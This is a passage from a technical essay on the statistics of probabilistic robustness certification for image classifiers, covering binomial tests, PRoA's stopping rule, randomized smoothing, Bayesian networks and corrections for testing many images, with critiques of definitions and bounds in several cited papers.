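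A perturbation passes the check if it changes each of the network's output scores by less than half the gap between the top two. The top class then cannot change, so for a correctly classified image, the failure rate is at most 1 − μ. A correct version of the definition would therefore call an input probabilistically robust if r(x) ≤ κ, without any outer probability, and state the confidence level as a property of the test:

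if r(x) > κ, then Pr_S( the test certifies x ) ≤ α.

The strict inequality in the printed definition causes a smaller problem. No probability is less than zero, so when the tolerance κ is zero, the condition excludes every input, even those with no adversarial examples. Yet the paper describes probabilistic and worst-case robustness as "equivalent" (its quotation marks) at zero tolerance.

### The definition in Mu and Lim's table

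Mu and Lim compare several meanings of robustness in a table. One row defines "probabilistic robustness" at an input as r(x) ≤ κ. The next defines "probabilistic robust accuracy" as

Pr( Pr_x′( h(x′) ≠ y ) > κ ) ≤ α,

with α strictly between 0 and 1. The outer probability has no subscript. By the paper's own convention, random variables are in bold type, and in this formula only x′ is bold. The inner probability has already averaged over x′, so nothing random remains, and the outer probability is again 0 or 1. It is at most α exactly when r(x) ≤ κ.

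Read literally, the two rows therefore define the same condition, yet Mu and Lim label the first "unverifiable from samples" and the second computable. Their explanation of the second row shows that they had a test in mind. They write that when the condition doesn't hold, we simply have no information. This fairly describes an input that does not pass a test, but it does not fit the printed formula, because if the formula is false, we know that r(x) > κ.

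Again, the repair comes later in the paper. There, Mu and Lim separate the event that the input really is probabilistically robust from the event that "our evidence says" it is, and require the second to have a probability below α when the first is false. The evidence is the sample, so the printed condition should be replaced by an outcome of the test:

T(x, S) = 1, where Pr_S( T(x, S) = 1 ) ≤ α whenever r(x) > κ.

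T is 1 if the test certifies the input and 0 otherwise. Unlike the printed condition, T depends on the sample. An image with a failure rate of 2% passes the 59-copy test about 30% of the time, so the same image may pass one run of the test and fail the next. Its chance of passing also depends on n, which does not appear in the printed definition.

When Mu and Lim later move from single inputs to a population, they write another probability around the condition r(x) ≤ κ. In that expression, which is well formed, x and y are random and the outer probability is over inputs. The same nested form therefore means different things in different parts of the paper.

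Neither definition appears to have hindered the statistics that follow it, and neither has a published correction on record. The university repository's entry for the conference version of PRoA (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2023) lists no correction, and the preprint page of Mu and Lim, dated August 2025, shows no revision.

A probability can express uncertainty about a fixed number, but this doesn't justify either formula as printed, because neither paper specifies a prior. Mu and Lim mention this use of probability for a verifier that has not finished its work, where we could ask how probable it is that the input is robust, given what the verifier has found so far. For r(x), such a probability requires a prior, a statement of how plausible each failure rate was before the test, and the result depends on it. If all failure rates from 0 to 100% were equally plausible, 59 copies without an error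 would make the probability of r(x) ≤ 5% about 95.4%. If we instead had reason to think that 99 out of 100 such images have a failure rate of 6% and the hundredth never fails, the same 59 copies would give a probability of only 28%.

### The form inherited from learning theory

The two-parameter form comes from "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a theory of learning from examples that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learning algorithm receives a random training set T and produces a classifier h_T. A typical guarantee is

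Pr_T( err(h_T) ≤ κ ) ≥ 1 − α,

where err(h_T) is the probability that the classifier errs on a new input. "Approximately" refers to the small error κ, and "probably" to the chance α of an unlucky training set. Here the outer probability can lie strictly between 0 and 1, because a different training set gives a different classifier. In a robustness test, the classifier and the input are both fixed. Anyone who copies the PAC form without putting something that depends on the sample inside the outer brackets gets a probability of 0 or 1, which may be how the two printed definitions came about.

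Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, extend this form of guarantee to whole classifiers. They draw a random sample of inputs and determine the classifier's robustness at each one. The sample must be large enough to form an ε-net, meaning that it includes a point from every sufficiently probable region of a certain kind. The required size does not depend on the number of input dimensions, which is useful for images. Here "probably" refers to the random draw of inputs.

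### One name for two quantities

In their 2024 paper, Zhang and Sun define probabilistic robust accuracy as

Pr_(x,y)( h(x) = y and Pr_x′( h(x′) ≠ h(x) ) ≤ κ ).

The outer probability is explicitly over labelled inputs, and there is no α. The quantity is a fixed property of the classifier, the population and the perturbation distribution, whether or not anyone runs a test. This suits a paper about the best score any classifier could reach, since that limit should not depend on how many perturbations a tester samples.

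Mu and Lim call the true share of inputs with r(x) ≤ κ "probabilistic robustness". They reserve "probabilistic robust accuracy" for the version with α, which they estimate from the share of test cases that pass. Their table seems to separate true properties from measured ones in the same way. "Adversarial robustness" is the true property, which nobody can compute, and "adversarial accuracy" is what an attack measures. For Zhang and Sun, "accuracy" includes the requirement that the unperturbed input be classified correctly. Both uses are reasonable, but they refer to different quantities.

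In the population where 90% of images have a failure rate of 2% and the rest have 6%, a classifier that labels every unperturbed image correctly has a probabilistic robust accuracy, in Zhang and Sun's sense, of 90% at κ = 5%. But the expected certified share is only about 28% with the 59-copy test at α = 5%. With 1,000 copies per image and the same κ and α, it rises to about 90% for the same classifier. The 28% figure therefore mostly reflects the small number of copies per image.

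Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend call the measured quantity "probabilistically certified accuracy", a name less likely to mislead. Zhang and Sun's definition has the advantage of giving a classifier one true value at a given κ. The measured share is meaningful only together with the sample size, the test and α.

### Randomized smoothing

In randomized smoothing, the tester also classifies many noisy copies of an input, but the result is a worst-case guarantee. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as Cohen and colleagues introduced it in 2019.

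The method replaces the classifier h with a smoothed classifier g. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of x and takes the majority vote of h's labels. Suppose h labels a noisy copy of x "cat" with probability p. An attacker who moves x by a distance R also moves the centre of the noise, so we need to know how much this can lower p.

The answer comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result of 1933 about the best way to tell two distributions apart. Among all classifiers that label a share p of the noisy copies "cat", the one that suffers most from the move has a flat boundary at right angles to it. For that classifier, the share after the move is

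Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For any other classifier the share is at least as large. It stays above one half, so that "cat" keeps its majority, as long as

R < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Within this distance, measured as ordinary Euclidean length, the smoothed classifier has no adversarial example.

Since nobody knows p exactly, the tester replaces it with a lower limit L(S) calculated from a sample of votes. This is where the outer probability enters:

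Pr_S( L(S) ≤ p ) ≥ 1 − α.

Whenever L(S) ≤ p, the radius calculated from L(S) is no larger than the one calculated from p, so it is safe. For example, if the classifier labels all 59 noisy copies "cat", L is 95.05% at α = 5%, and the certified radius is 1.65σ. This closely matches the margin of 1.64 standard deviations for a 5% failure rate in the earlier linear classifier example, because a flat boundary is the worst case here. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise typically has a length of about 55σ, so the certified radius is only about 3% of that length.

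This guarantee has no tolerance κ. If the lower limit is correct, no perturbation within the radius changes g's answer, and the only randomness comes from the sample of votes. However, the guarantee applies to g and not to the original classifier h, which may still have adversarial examples very close to x. Using g also takes more computation, since each answer requires many runs of h, and a finite vote can occasionally produce the wrong majority.

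Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend list randomized smoothing among methods that certify probabilistic rather than deterministic robustness. This is correct in that the certificate may be wrong with probability α, but it groups randomized smoothing, which makes a claim about all perturbations, with methods that make claims about most of them.

Delattre and colleagues extend the method to inputs that combine an image with text, such as posts checked by a safety filter. A picture and a caption may each be harmless alone but harmful together. An attacker can change both, and they show that separate certificates for the image and the text do not certify the pair. For each allowed change to the text, the new method finds the lowest score that an allowed change to the image could produce, then takes the lowest of these scores. If that score is above the threshold, the filter's "unsafe" verdict is certified.

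That threshold need not be one half. With a threshold t, the radius for images alone becomes

σ · ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(t) ).

If half of the noisy copies are flagged as unsafe, a threshold of 50% gives a radius of zero, while a threshold of 10% gives 1.28σ. The radius is larger because weaker evidence is enough to call the input unsafe. Changing the threshold t, like changing κ, can raise a certified figure without changing the network. However, t sets the share of noisy votes needed for a verdict, whereas κ sets the share of perturbations allowed to cause an error.

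### Networks with random weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single fixed value for each weight. This distribution, called the posterior, represents the remaining uncertainty about the weights given the training data. Each draw from it gives an ordinary network, and different draws may classify the same image differently.

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, define robustness for such networks by the probability

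q = Pr_w( some x′ in the neighbourhood of x gets a different answer from x ).

Here q is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior changes its answer somewhere in the neighbourhood. The input is fixed, but q can still lie strictly between 0 and 1 because the weights are random. The condition inside the brackets concerns the worst-case perturbation, not a random one. Cardelli and colleagues prefer the worst-case condition because random perturbations would hardly ever produce an adversarial example. They call a network safe at x with probability at least 1 − η if q ≤ η.

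In one version of the definition, the network's answer is drawn at random from its class probabilities. An image is then likely to count as unsafe if the network gives two classes similarly high probabilities. Another version uses the class probabilities directly and depends on whether any neighbour changes them by more than a set amount.

To estimate q, Cardelli and colleagues draw n sets of weights, run a formal verifier on each resulting network, and calculate the share q̂ for which it finds a change of answer. They require

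Pr_w₁,…,wₙ( |q̂ − q| > θ ) ≤ γ,

so the estimate may miss by more than θ with a probability of at most γ. This adds another level of probability. The weights are random in the definition of q, and the sample of n weight vectors is random in its estimate. A result might be that at most 10% of networks drawn from the posterior have an adversarial example near x, with a 5% risk that the estimation procedure misses by more than its stated error.

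A standard bound gives a sufficient sample size of

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²).

This requires 738 networks when θ and γ are both 5%, and 18,445 when θ is reduced to 1%. Each network must be verified separately, which is often slow. Cardelli and colleagues therefore use a bound that needs fewer samples when q is close to 0 or 1, and check after each draw whether they have enough. For example, if an interim 99% confidence interval places q below 5%, their formula requires 195 networks instead of 738 with θ and γ at 5%.

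In the conference version of the paper, Cardelli and colleagues explain that PAC bounds on a network's error do not answer their question because those bounds concern errors on new inputs, whereas q concerns whether the network's answer changes around one given input, whatever its correct label.

The values θ and γ cover only the error from drawing a finite number of networks. For most Bayesian neural networks, the exact posterior is too hard to compute, so in practice the weights come from an approximation. The experiments compare three such approximations on handwritten digits and two classes of traffic sign. Even a very large sample only estimates q for the approximate posterior, which may differ from q for the exact posterior by more than θ.

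## How sampling brings in the significance level

Many published failure rates have no significance level. Robey and colleagues and the PRBench team compared the share of failures among 100 copies with the tolerance κ, but that share can fall on the wrong side of κ by chance. An image with a true failure rate of 2% shows at most one failure in 100 copies about 40% of the time, and would then seem to meet a tolerance of 1%. Mu and Lim criticise this practice as unreliable and instead propose a hypothesis test on each image, which introduces the significance level α.

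### The exact binomial test

The tester fixes n, κ and α before drawing anything, then draws n perturbed copies and counts k failures. Write Bin(n, κ) for the number of failures among n copies that each fail with probability κ. The tester adds up the binomial probabilities of 0, 1, …, k failures to get

P(Bin(n, κ) ≤ k)

and certifies the image if this number, the p-value, is at most α. The null hypothesis covers every failure rate above κ, but higher rates make a low count even less likely, so checking κ is enough. The test is "exact" because it uses the binomial probabilities themselves, where older methods replace them with a normal curve.

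If no copy fails, only the first term of the sum remains, and the condition becomes (1 − κ)ⁿ ≤ α. Taking logarithms gives the smallest sample that can earn a certificate:

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − κ).

| Tolerance κ | Significance level α | Copies needed with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 22 |
| 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 135 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 6,905 |

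When α and κ are both 5%, the required sample size n is 59. Making α fifty times stricter raises n to 135, while making κ fifty times stricter raises it to 2,995. For small κ, ln(1 − κ) is close to −κ, so n is roughly ln(1/α)/κ, which grows in proportion to 1/κ but only with the logarithm of 1/α. At α = 5%, the logarithm is about 3. This gives the "rule of 3/n" that Agresti and Coull (1998) mention in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, which says that after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

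A very small α therefore makes a claim look strict while requiring few extra samples, so κ is more important to check. Testing 100 copies establishes little, because the formula gives a p-value of 37% for a tolerance of 1% even if none of them fails.

### Missed certificates

The significance level limits only false certificates, so an image whose failure rate is within the tolerance can still fail to be certified. With 59 copies and κ = 5%, an image with a true failure rate of 1% passes only if all 59 copies succeed, which has probability 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55%. At a failure rate of 4%, also within the tolerance, the probability is about 9%.

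A larger sample lets the test allow some failures. At κ = α = 5%, it allows one failure from 93 copies on, and two from 124. Between these thresholds, each extra copy lowers an image's chance of passing. With 92 copies, the test still allows no failures, so the image with a 1% failure rate passes only 40% of the time. Adding one more copy raises this to 76%, because the test then allows one failure.

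Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, give an exact formula for such probabilities. They study selective predictors, systems that answer only when they seem reliable enough and otherwise abstain, and they ask how often a finite sample can certify the error rate of the answers. That is also a question about a count of independent failures, so the formula carries over. Let k\* be the largest count that still passes, that is, the largest k with P(Bin(n, κ) ≤ k) ≤ α. An image with failure rate r then receives its certificate with probability

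P(Bin(n, r) ≤ k\*).

The tolerance and the significance level determine k\*, and an image's chance of passing then depends only on its true failure rate. Before drawing any copies, a tester can therefore calculate how often images with a given failure rate will pass. In 432 simulated settings, the predicted and observed pass rates differed by 0.00067 on average.

The formula gives the following sample sizes for an 80% chance of a certificate at κ = α = 5%. The last three come from a normal approximation to the formula.

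| True failure rate | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 124 |
| 2% | 234 |
| 3% | about 600 |
| 4% | about 2,700 |
| 4.9% | about 290,000 |

The required sample size grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between r(x) and κ. Priye and colleagues report the same pattern for a tolerance of 10%. With α = 5% and a true error rate of 5%, one certificate needs 179 examples. Fifty simultaneous certificates need 450 each, because each must use a fiftieth of α. If the true error rate is 9%, each of the fifty needs 13,407.

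No fixed sample size can reliably distinguish failure rates just below κ from those just above it. For a given n, the probability of passing is a smooth function of the failure rate. It must be at most α for rates above κ, so it cannot be much more than α for rates just below. If κ is 5%, for example, an image with a failure rate of 4.999% has practically the same chance of a certificate as one with 5.001%.

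This limits a claim by Mu and Lim. They run a second test, which can show that r(x) exceeds κ, and state that with sufficient samples one of the two tests will reach a conclusion for every input. That is true of any single input whose failure rate differs from κ. But the number of samples needed depends on the unknown r(x), and no sample size is sufficient for all inputs at once. Their next step assumes that the probability of missing a robust input is below α, and a tester cannot guarantee this by choosing n in advance.

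### Looking more than once

Drawing more copies after an image fails a check raises the probability of a false certificate. Suppose a tester checks an image at 59 copies with no failures allowed. If it fails, the tester extends the sample to 93 copies with one failure allowed, and then to 124 with two. Each check on its own has a false-certificate probability of at most 5%. But for an image whose failure rate is barely above 5%, the probability of passing at least one check is 4.8% after the first, 7.5% after the second and 9.3% after the third.

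Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems* (2016), show what happens when a limit meant for one sample size is checked repeatedly. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent results between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its true mean. Its margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and is valid for one n, chosen beforehand. In a simulation of 1,000 random walks with no true drift, about 25% crossed a 5% Hoeffding limit at some point in the first 100,000 steps. Zhao and colleagues prove that such a walk eventually crosses any limit of this form.

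The remedy is to widen the margin slightly as the sample size n grows, by a term that depends on log log n. None of the 1,000 simulated walks crossed the wider limit. The tester can then check the result after every draw and stop whenever it seems clear, and the bound on the error probability still holds.

### How PRoA decides when to stop

PRoA, the method of Zhang and colleagues, applies this inequality to robustness. The user sets κ and α, and the program draws perturbed copies in batches until it can decide.

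The program counts stable copies, meaning those that pass the half-gap check on the output scores, rather than correctly labelled ones. Suppose a network gives a photograph 0.80 for "cat" and 0.15 for "dog", so half the gap is 0.325. A rotated copy with 0.45 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog" still gets the right label, but it counts as unstable because the "cat" score has moved by 0.35. Some robust images will therefore never get a certificate, however many copies the program draws. The label can be read from the scores, so counting wrong labels directly would be just as valid and less wasteful.

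Let m be the share of stable copies among the J drawn so far. The margin of error is

e(J) = √( (0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ J + 1) + ln(24/α)/1.8) / J ).

The program certifies the image once m − e(J) ≥ 1 − κ, and declares it not robust once m + e(J) < 1 − κ. If neither condition holds, it draws another batch, up to a limit set by the user, and then leaves the image undecided. The inequality of Zhao and colleagues uses the constant 12 and covers errors in one direction. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) already used a version with 24, which covers errors in both directions.

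The margin is so wide that, with κ = 5%, α = 10⁻⁴ and no unstable copies at all, PRoA can certify an image only after about 3,830 draws. The exact test for a fixed sample needs 180. The ordinary Hoeffding inequality, with n fixed in advance, requires 1,981, eleven times as many as the exact test, because its margin is equally wide whether failures are very rare or make up half the sample. The exact test accounts for the lower variance of rare failures. Allowing sampling to stop at any time then roughly doubles the Hoeffding number.

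In exchange, the tester can validly keep sampling borderline images without guessing their failure rates beforehand. PRoA also finishes quickly on images that clearly fail: if half the copies are unstable, it can declare the image not robust after about 45 draws. A tester who requires 59 copies without a failure can also save draws on bad images by stopping at the first failure, but cannot then conclude that the failure rate exceeds κ.

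Other ways to look repeatedly need fewer copies. A tester can run the exact test several times and give the first look half of α, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. The probabilities of a false certificate then add up to at most α, however many looks there are. At κ = 5% and α = 10⁻⁴, a photograph without failures passes the first look at 194 copies, only 14 more than the fixed test needs. Kuchibhotla and Zheng (2020) use a more refined method. They construct intervals that are valid at every sample size and show that these improve on those built from Hoeffding's and similar inequalities.

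### PRoA's results on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues tested 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on 18-layer networks, with κ = 5% and three values of α. Under random rotations of up to 35 degrees in either direction, they certified these shares for the ordinarily trained network:

| Significance level α | Certified share | Draws needed without an unstable copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 32.0% | about 3,830 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 31.5% | about 9,480 |
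| 10⁻³⁰ | 30.3% | about 17,170 |

The last column follows from the formula for e(J). Making α smaller by a factor of 10²⁶ lowered the certified share by only 1.7 percentage points. The sample has to grow by a factor of four and a half, and few images seem to have had failure rates close enough to 5% for the wider margin to matter. In a few other rows, the certified share is slightly higher at a stricter α, such as 84.1% at 10⁻⁴ and 84.8% at 10⁻¹⁵ for brightness and contrast changes. A stricter test cannot cause such a rise, so it is probably noise from drawing new images or new perturbations.

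The 32.0% lies between two other measurements of the same network. Zhang and colleagues searched a grid of angles for errors and found none for 26.9% of images. At random angles, the network was right 76.8% of the time. Accuracy at random angles is much higher because many images fail at more than one angle in twenty but still succeed at most of them. A network trained against attacks had nearly the same accuracy at random angles, 74.5%, but a certified share of only 15.4%. Less decisive output scores could explain some of that drop, since they make the stability check harder to pass. They can't explain all of it, because the share of images with no errors in the grid search also fell, to 16.5%.

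In a separate comparison under brightness and contrast changes, with α = 10⁻¹⁰ and a limit of 10,000 draws, PRoA left 14 of 500 images undecided. SRC, a competing method based on random sampling, left 82 undecided, and PRoA decided 80 of those. By the printed formula, an image stays undecided with these settings if between about 0.8% and 9.2% of its copies are unstable. At α = 10⁻³⁰, the formula requires about 17,170 draws even for an image with no unstable copies, so the rotation results at that level must have used either a higher limit or a narrower margin than the printed one.

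The number of draws varied with the difficulty of the decision. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, a 50-layer network needed an average of 2,420 draws per image under blurring and 7,930 under brightness and contrast changes. Blurring was so damaging that only 17% of images were certified, and PRoA could reject most of the others early. For most other perturbations, PRoA took longer than the methods with fixed samples. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to error bounds that are not tight enough.

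### Two failures in thirty copies

Mu and Lim recommend the exact test over an approximation, the Agresti–Coull interval, which they say PRoA uses. To compute this interval, one adds a few imaginary failures and an equal number of imaginary successes to the sample, about two of each for a two-sided 95% interval. One then applies the textbook formula, which gives the estimated failure rate a margin based on the normal curve.

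Mu and Lim give an example with 2 failures in 30 copies and a tolerance of 1%. The exact p-value is 0.9967, so the image gets no certificate. The Agresti–Coull lower limit on the failure rate is 0.0153. Since this is above 1%, they conclude that the approximation would reject the null hypothesis r(x) > κ and certify the image. They therefore conclude that it overstates the evidence.

Both numbers are correct, but they belong to tests in opposite directions. A lower limit of 1.53% is evidence that the failure rate is above 1%, which is the null hypothesis. To certify the image, a tester needs an upper limit of at most 1%, and the Agresti–Coull upper limit here is about 19%. In the other direction, the exact test gives a probability of 0.036 for 2 or more failures at a failure rate of 1%. This is below 0.05, so the exact test also indicates that the failure rate exceeds the tolerance. The methods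 agree in both directions, and because the exact lower limit is about 1.2%, they would disagree only for a κ between 1.2% and 1.5%.

The criticism also misses PRoA, where the interval serves only as a baseline for comparison. PRoA's own certificates rest on the adaptive inequality, which is valid at any sample size. (The formula that Zhang and colleagues print under the name Agresti–Coull is in fact a related one, the score interval, which Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927.)

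Mu and Lim cite Agresti and Coull for the claim that the approximation may perform badly in very small samples or when the true proportion is near 0 or 1. Agresti and Coull conclude nearly the opposite in their 1998 article. They calculated how often nominal 95% intervals contain the true proportion, averaged over all proportions from 0 to 1. With 30 trials, the exact interval contained it 97.3% of the time, the score interval 95.2% and the unadjusted textbook interval only 87.5%. Because counts are whole numbers, the exact interval can rarely have exactly 95% coverage and has to err upwards. The coverage of the adjusted interval, now named after Agresti and Coull, never fell below 92% for samples larger than ten, whatever the true proportion. They judge it adequate for practical use at essentially any sample size. The unadjusted interval does have the weakness that Mu and Lim describe, as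 does the score interval to a lesser degree, with coverage that drops to about 84% in narrow regions close to 0 and 1.

The exact test is still the better choice for certification, for a different reason. Agresti and Coull were interested in two-sided intervals and average performance, while a certificate makes a one-sided claim at one particular κ, usually close to zero. For κ = α = 5% and a sample without failures, the methods compare as follows:

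| Method (upper limit at 5%) | Copies needed | Chance of a false certificate just above κ |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted textbook interval | 1 | 95% |
| Score interval | 52 | 6.9% |
| Exact test | 59 | 4.8% |
| Agresti–Coull interval | 63 | 3.9% |

The unadjusted interval shrinks to a single point when there are no failures, so it would certify an image after one copy. The score interval violates the promised 5% limit. The Agresti–Coull interval meets it in this case and is slightly more conservative than the exact test. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) gives formulas for the extra observations an exact interval needs. Here the exact test needs seven more copies than the score interval, which adds only seven runs of the classifier.

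### The probability that a certificate is wrong

The significance level α limits the chance that the test certifies an image when r(x) > κ. Mu and Lim write that α also represents "the failure rate of our conclusion", which is easily read as the probability that a certified image has r(x) > κ. α does not limit that probability, because it also depends on how common such images are. If someone tested only images with a failure rate of 6%, the 59-copy test would certify about 2.6% of them, and all of those certificates would be wrong.

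The α of 5% is the worst-case chance of a false certificate, which applies to images with failure rates barely above the tolerance. The chance is lower for worse images. With 59 copies, an image with a failure rate of 10% passes only 0.2% of the time. Agresti and Coull observe that statistical theory defines confidence by this worst case, while most practitioners probably think of it as average performance.

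A probability that this particular image is robust requires a prior. Under the uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible, the plausibility of each rate r after n copies without a failure is proportional to (1 − r)ⁿ, the probability of seeing no failure at that rate. The probability that the failure rate exceeds κ is the part of the area under this curve to the right of κ:

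P(r(x) > κ | no failures) = (1 − κ)ⁿ⁺¹.

For 59 copies and κ = 5%, the posterior probability that r(x) exceeds 5% is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, the complement of the earlier 95.4%. The exact p-value is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The two are close because the uniform prior acts like one extra successful copy.

With other priors they differ. Agresti and Coull point out that the centre of their 95% interval is the Bayesian estimate under a bell-shaped prior with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of about 22%. With this prior, the same 59 copies give a probability of about 18% that the failure rate exceeds 5%. A prior that is highest at zero, falls steadily and has a mean of 5% (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19) gives 1.8%. This third prior is the most realistic for a well-trained classifier under mild noise, because the other two are centred on a failure rate of 50%.

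Agresti and Coull mention that Bayesian intervals with weak priors also perform well by the usual standard of average behaviour over repeated samples. But for a single image with no failures, the result can still differ by a factor of ten between priors.

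## From single inputs to a whole test set

To describe a whole classifier, a tester runs the test on every image in a test set and reports the percentage that pass. Suppose 700 of 1,000 images pass the 59-copy test, with κ and α both at 5%. The 95% confidence level applies to each image separately, so it does not justify saying that 70% of inputs are robust "with 95% confidence", or that 95% of the certificates are correct.

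*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calls this kind of percentage "approximate" certified accuracy because any of the certificates it is based on may be wrong. Later work such as *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) also uses the term.

### The right percentage for the wrong images

The reported share of robust images can be too high or too low. If all 1,000 images had failure rates barely above 5%, none would be robust, but about 48 would pass by luck, giving a reported share of 4.8%. At least one image would almost certainly pass, although each has a chance of at most 5%. The reported share is too low in the earlier population, where 90% of images have a failure rate of 2% and the rest 6%. The test certifies about 28% of those images, although 90% are robust.

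Now suppose that 900 of the 1,000 images have failure rates just above the tolerance and pass 5% of the time. The other 100 have a failure rate of 1% and pass 55% of the time. On average, 45 images from the first group and 55 from the second receive certificates. The certified share is then 10%, which equals the true share, even though 45% of the certificates are false.

The same effect occurs in screening for a rare disease. When robust images are common, few certificates are false. With the same test and α, fewer than 1% of certificates are false in the population with 90% of images at 2%.

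### Limiting false certificates

If false certificates would have serious consequences, a tester may want to limit the probability of issuing at least one, called the family-wise error rate. This rate grows quickly with the number of tests. With only 14 images barely above the tolerance, each with a 5% chance of passing, it is 51%.

The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. For m images tested at level α, this gives

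Pr(at least one false certificate) ≤ mα.

The Bonferroni correction tests each of the m images at level α/m, which keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α. As *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes, this bound holds even if the tests are dependent. That paper applies the correction to the classes of a single input, where the counts for all classes come from the same noisy copies.

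For 1,000 images and α = 5%, each image must pass at a level of 0.005%. At κ = 5%, this raises the minimum sample for a certificate from 59 copies to 194, or to 238 for 10,000 images. Missed certificates are a bigger problem. An image with a 1% failure rate has only a 14% chance of producing no errors in 194 copies. To give it an 80% chance of a certificate, the tester needs 437 copies, compared with 124 for an image tested alone.

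Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, describe this correction as requiring too much computation to be practical for segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image and each pixel needs its own test. The required sample grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, so the number of pixels is only part of the difficulty. Pixels near the border between two objects also change class easily under noise, and a single unstable pixel could prevent certification of the whole image. Fischer and colleagues test every pixel, correct for the total number of tests, and let the classifier abstain on pixels that do not pass. They certified up to 88% of pixels as correct on Cityscapes and 55% on Pascal Context, two segmentation datasets.

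Holm's correction is never stricter than Bonferroni's and gives the same protection. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. Suppose each of 1,000 images gets 220 copies and 700 images have no failures. Bonferroni's correction certifies only those 700. Holm's certifies them too, then compares the next p-value with α/300, or 0.017%, so it also certifies images with one failure, whose p-value is 0.016%. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) recommends Holm's correction for counting how many of a model's predictions are robust.

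A less demanding aim is to limit the expected number of false certificates, which is at most α times the number of non-robust images. Testing 1,000 images at α = 0.1% keeps the expected number at or below one and requires at least 135 copies per image. The chance of at least one false certificate would still be 63% if all 1,000 images were barely above the tolerance and each passed with probability 0.1%.

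Cohen and colleagues used α = 0.1% on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so they should expect at most ten false certificates. The Bonferroni correction, which divides α by 10,000 here, would have reduced their certified radii only slightly, because they were already drawing 100,000 noisy copies per image to certify large radii. If all copies agree, the correction lowers the certified radius from 3.81σ to 3.60σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

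An error in the stated confidence level matters more when there are many inputs. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) sets α to 0.01 and states that each certificate holds with probability 99.9%, but an α of 0.01 corresponds to 99%. Over 1,000 inputs, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten at 99%, compared with at most one at 99.9%.

Neither of these aims directly limits the proportion of certificates that are false. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a method that does. It finds the largest j such that the j smallest p-values are all at most jα/m, and certifies those j images. For independent tests, the expected proportion of false certificates is then at most α. If 700 of 1,000 images have no failures in 66 copies, each has a p-value of 3.4%, which is below the limit of 3.5%, so all 700 are certified. But if 90% of the images have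 failure rates just above the tolerance, only about 82 images have no failures in 66 copies. The limit for 82 images is 0.4%, so the method certifies none of them.

### Bounds on the true share

To estimate the classifier's overall robustness, a tester doesn't need to know which certificates are false. Let P be the true share of robust inputs in the population and p the probability that a random input passes the test. Passes come from robust and non-robust inputs:

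p = P · b + (1 − P) · a,

where b and a are the average probabilities that a robust and a non-robust input pass. A valid test guarantees a ≤ α, and b cannot exceed 1. Therefore p ≤ P + (1 − P)α, which rearranges to

P ≥ (p − α)/(1 − α).

This lower bound holds for any valid test, however many robust images it misses. It also holds if we count an image as a pass or toward P only when the classifier labels the unperturbed image correctly. P is then the probabilistic robust accuracy.

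An upper bound needs another assumption. If the test also misses each robust input with probability at most α, then b ≥ 1 − α, so p ≥ P(1 − α) and

P ≤ p/(1 − α).

No fixed sample size can guarantee this assumption, because some images may have failure rates just below κ. In the population with 90% of images at a failure rate of 2%, p is 27.6% with 59 copies. The upper bound on the true share would be 29%, although the true share is 90%. The lower bound is 23.8%, which is correct but uninformative.

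The same reasoning limits the proportion of false certificates. In the long run it is at most

α(1 − p) / ((1 − α)p).

At α = 5%, this is 2.3% if 70% of inputs pass and 47% if 10% do. A high certified share is therefore evidence that most of the certificates are right.

Mu and Lim give similar bounds in their Lemma 4.1, but with 1 + α in the denominator of the lower bound. The cause is a wrong sign in the proof. Solving the equation for p above gives

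P = (p − a)/(b − a).

If c = 1 − b is the probability of missing a robust input, the denominator is 1 − c − a. Mu and Lim print 1 − c + a instead. In the example with 900 borderline images, p = 10%, a = 5% and c = 45%. The correct formula gives the true share, 10%, while theirs gives 8.3%.

Their lower bound, (p − α)/(1 + α), is still valid but looser than necessary, because dividing by 1 + α instead of 1 − α makes it smaller. If 700 of 1,000 images pass at α = 5% and we take p to be exactly 0.70, the correct bound is 0.65/0.95 = 68.4%, and Mu and Lim's is 0.65/1.05 = 61.9%. The wrong sign does not affect their upper bound, which has the same form as the one above and needs the same assumption about missed certificates.

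### Chance in the choice of images

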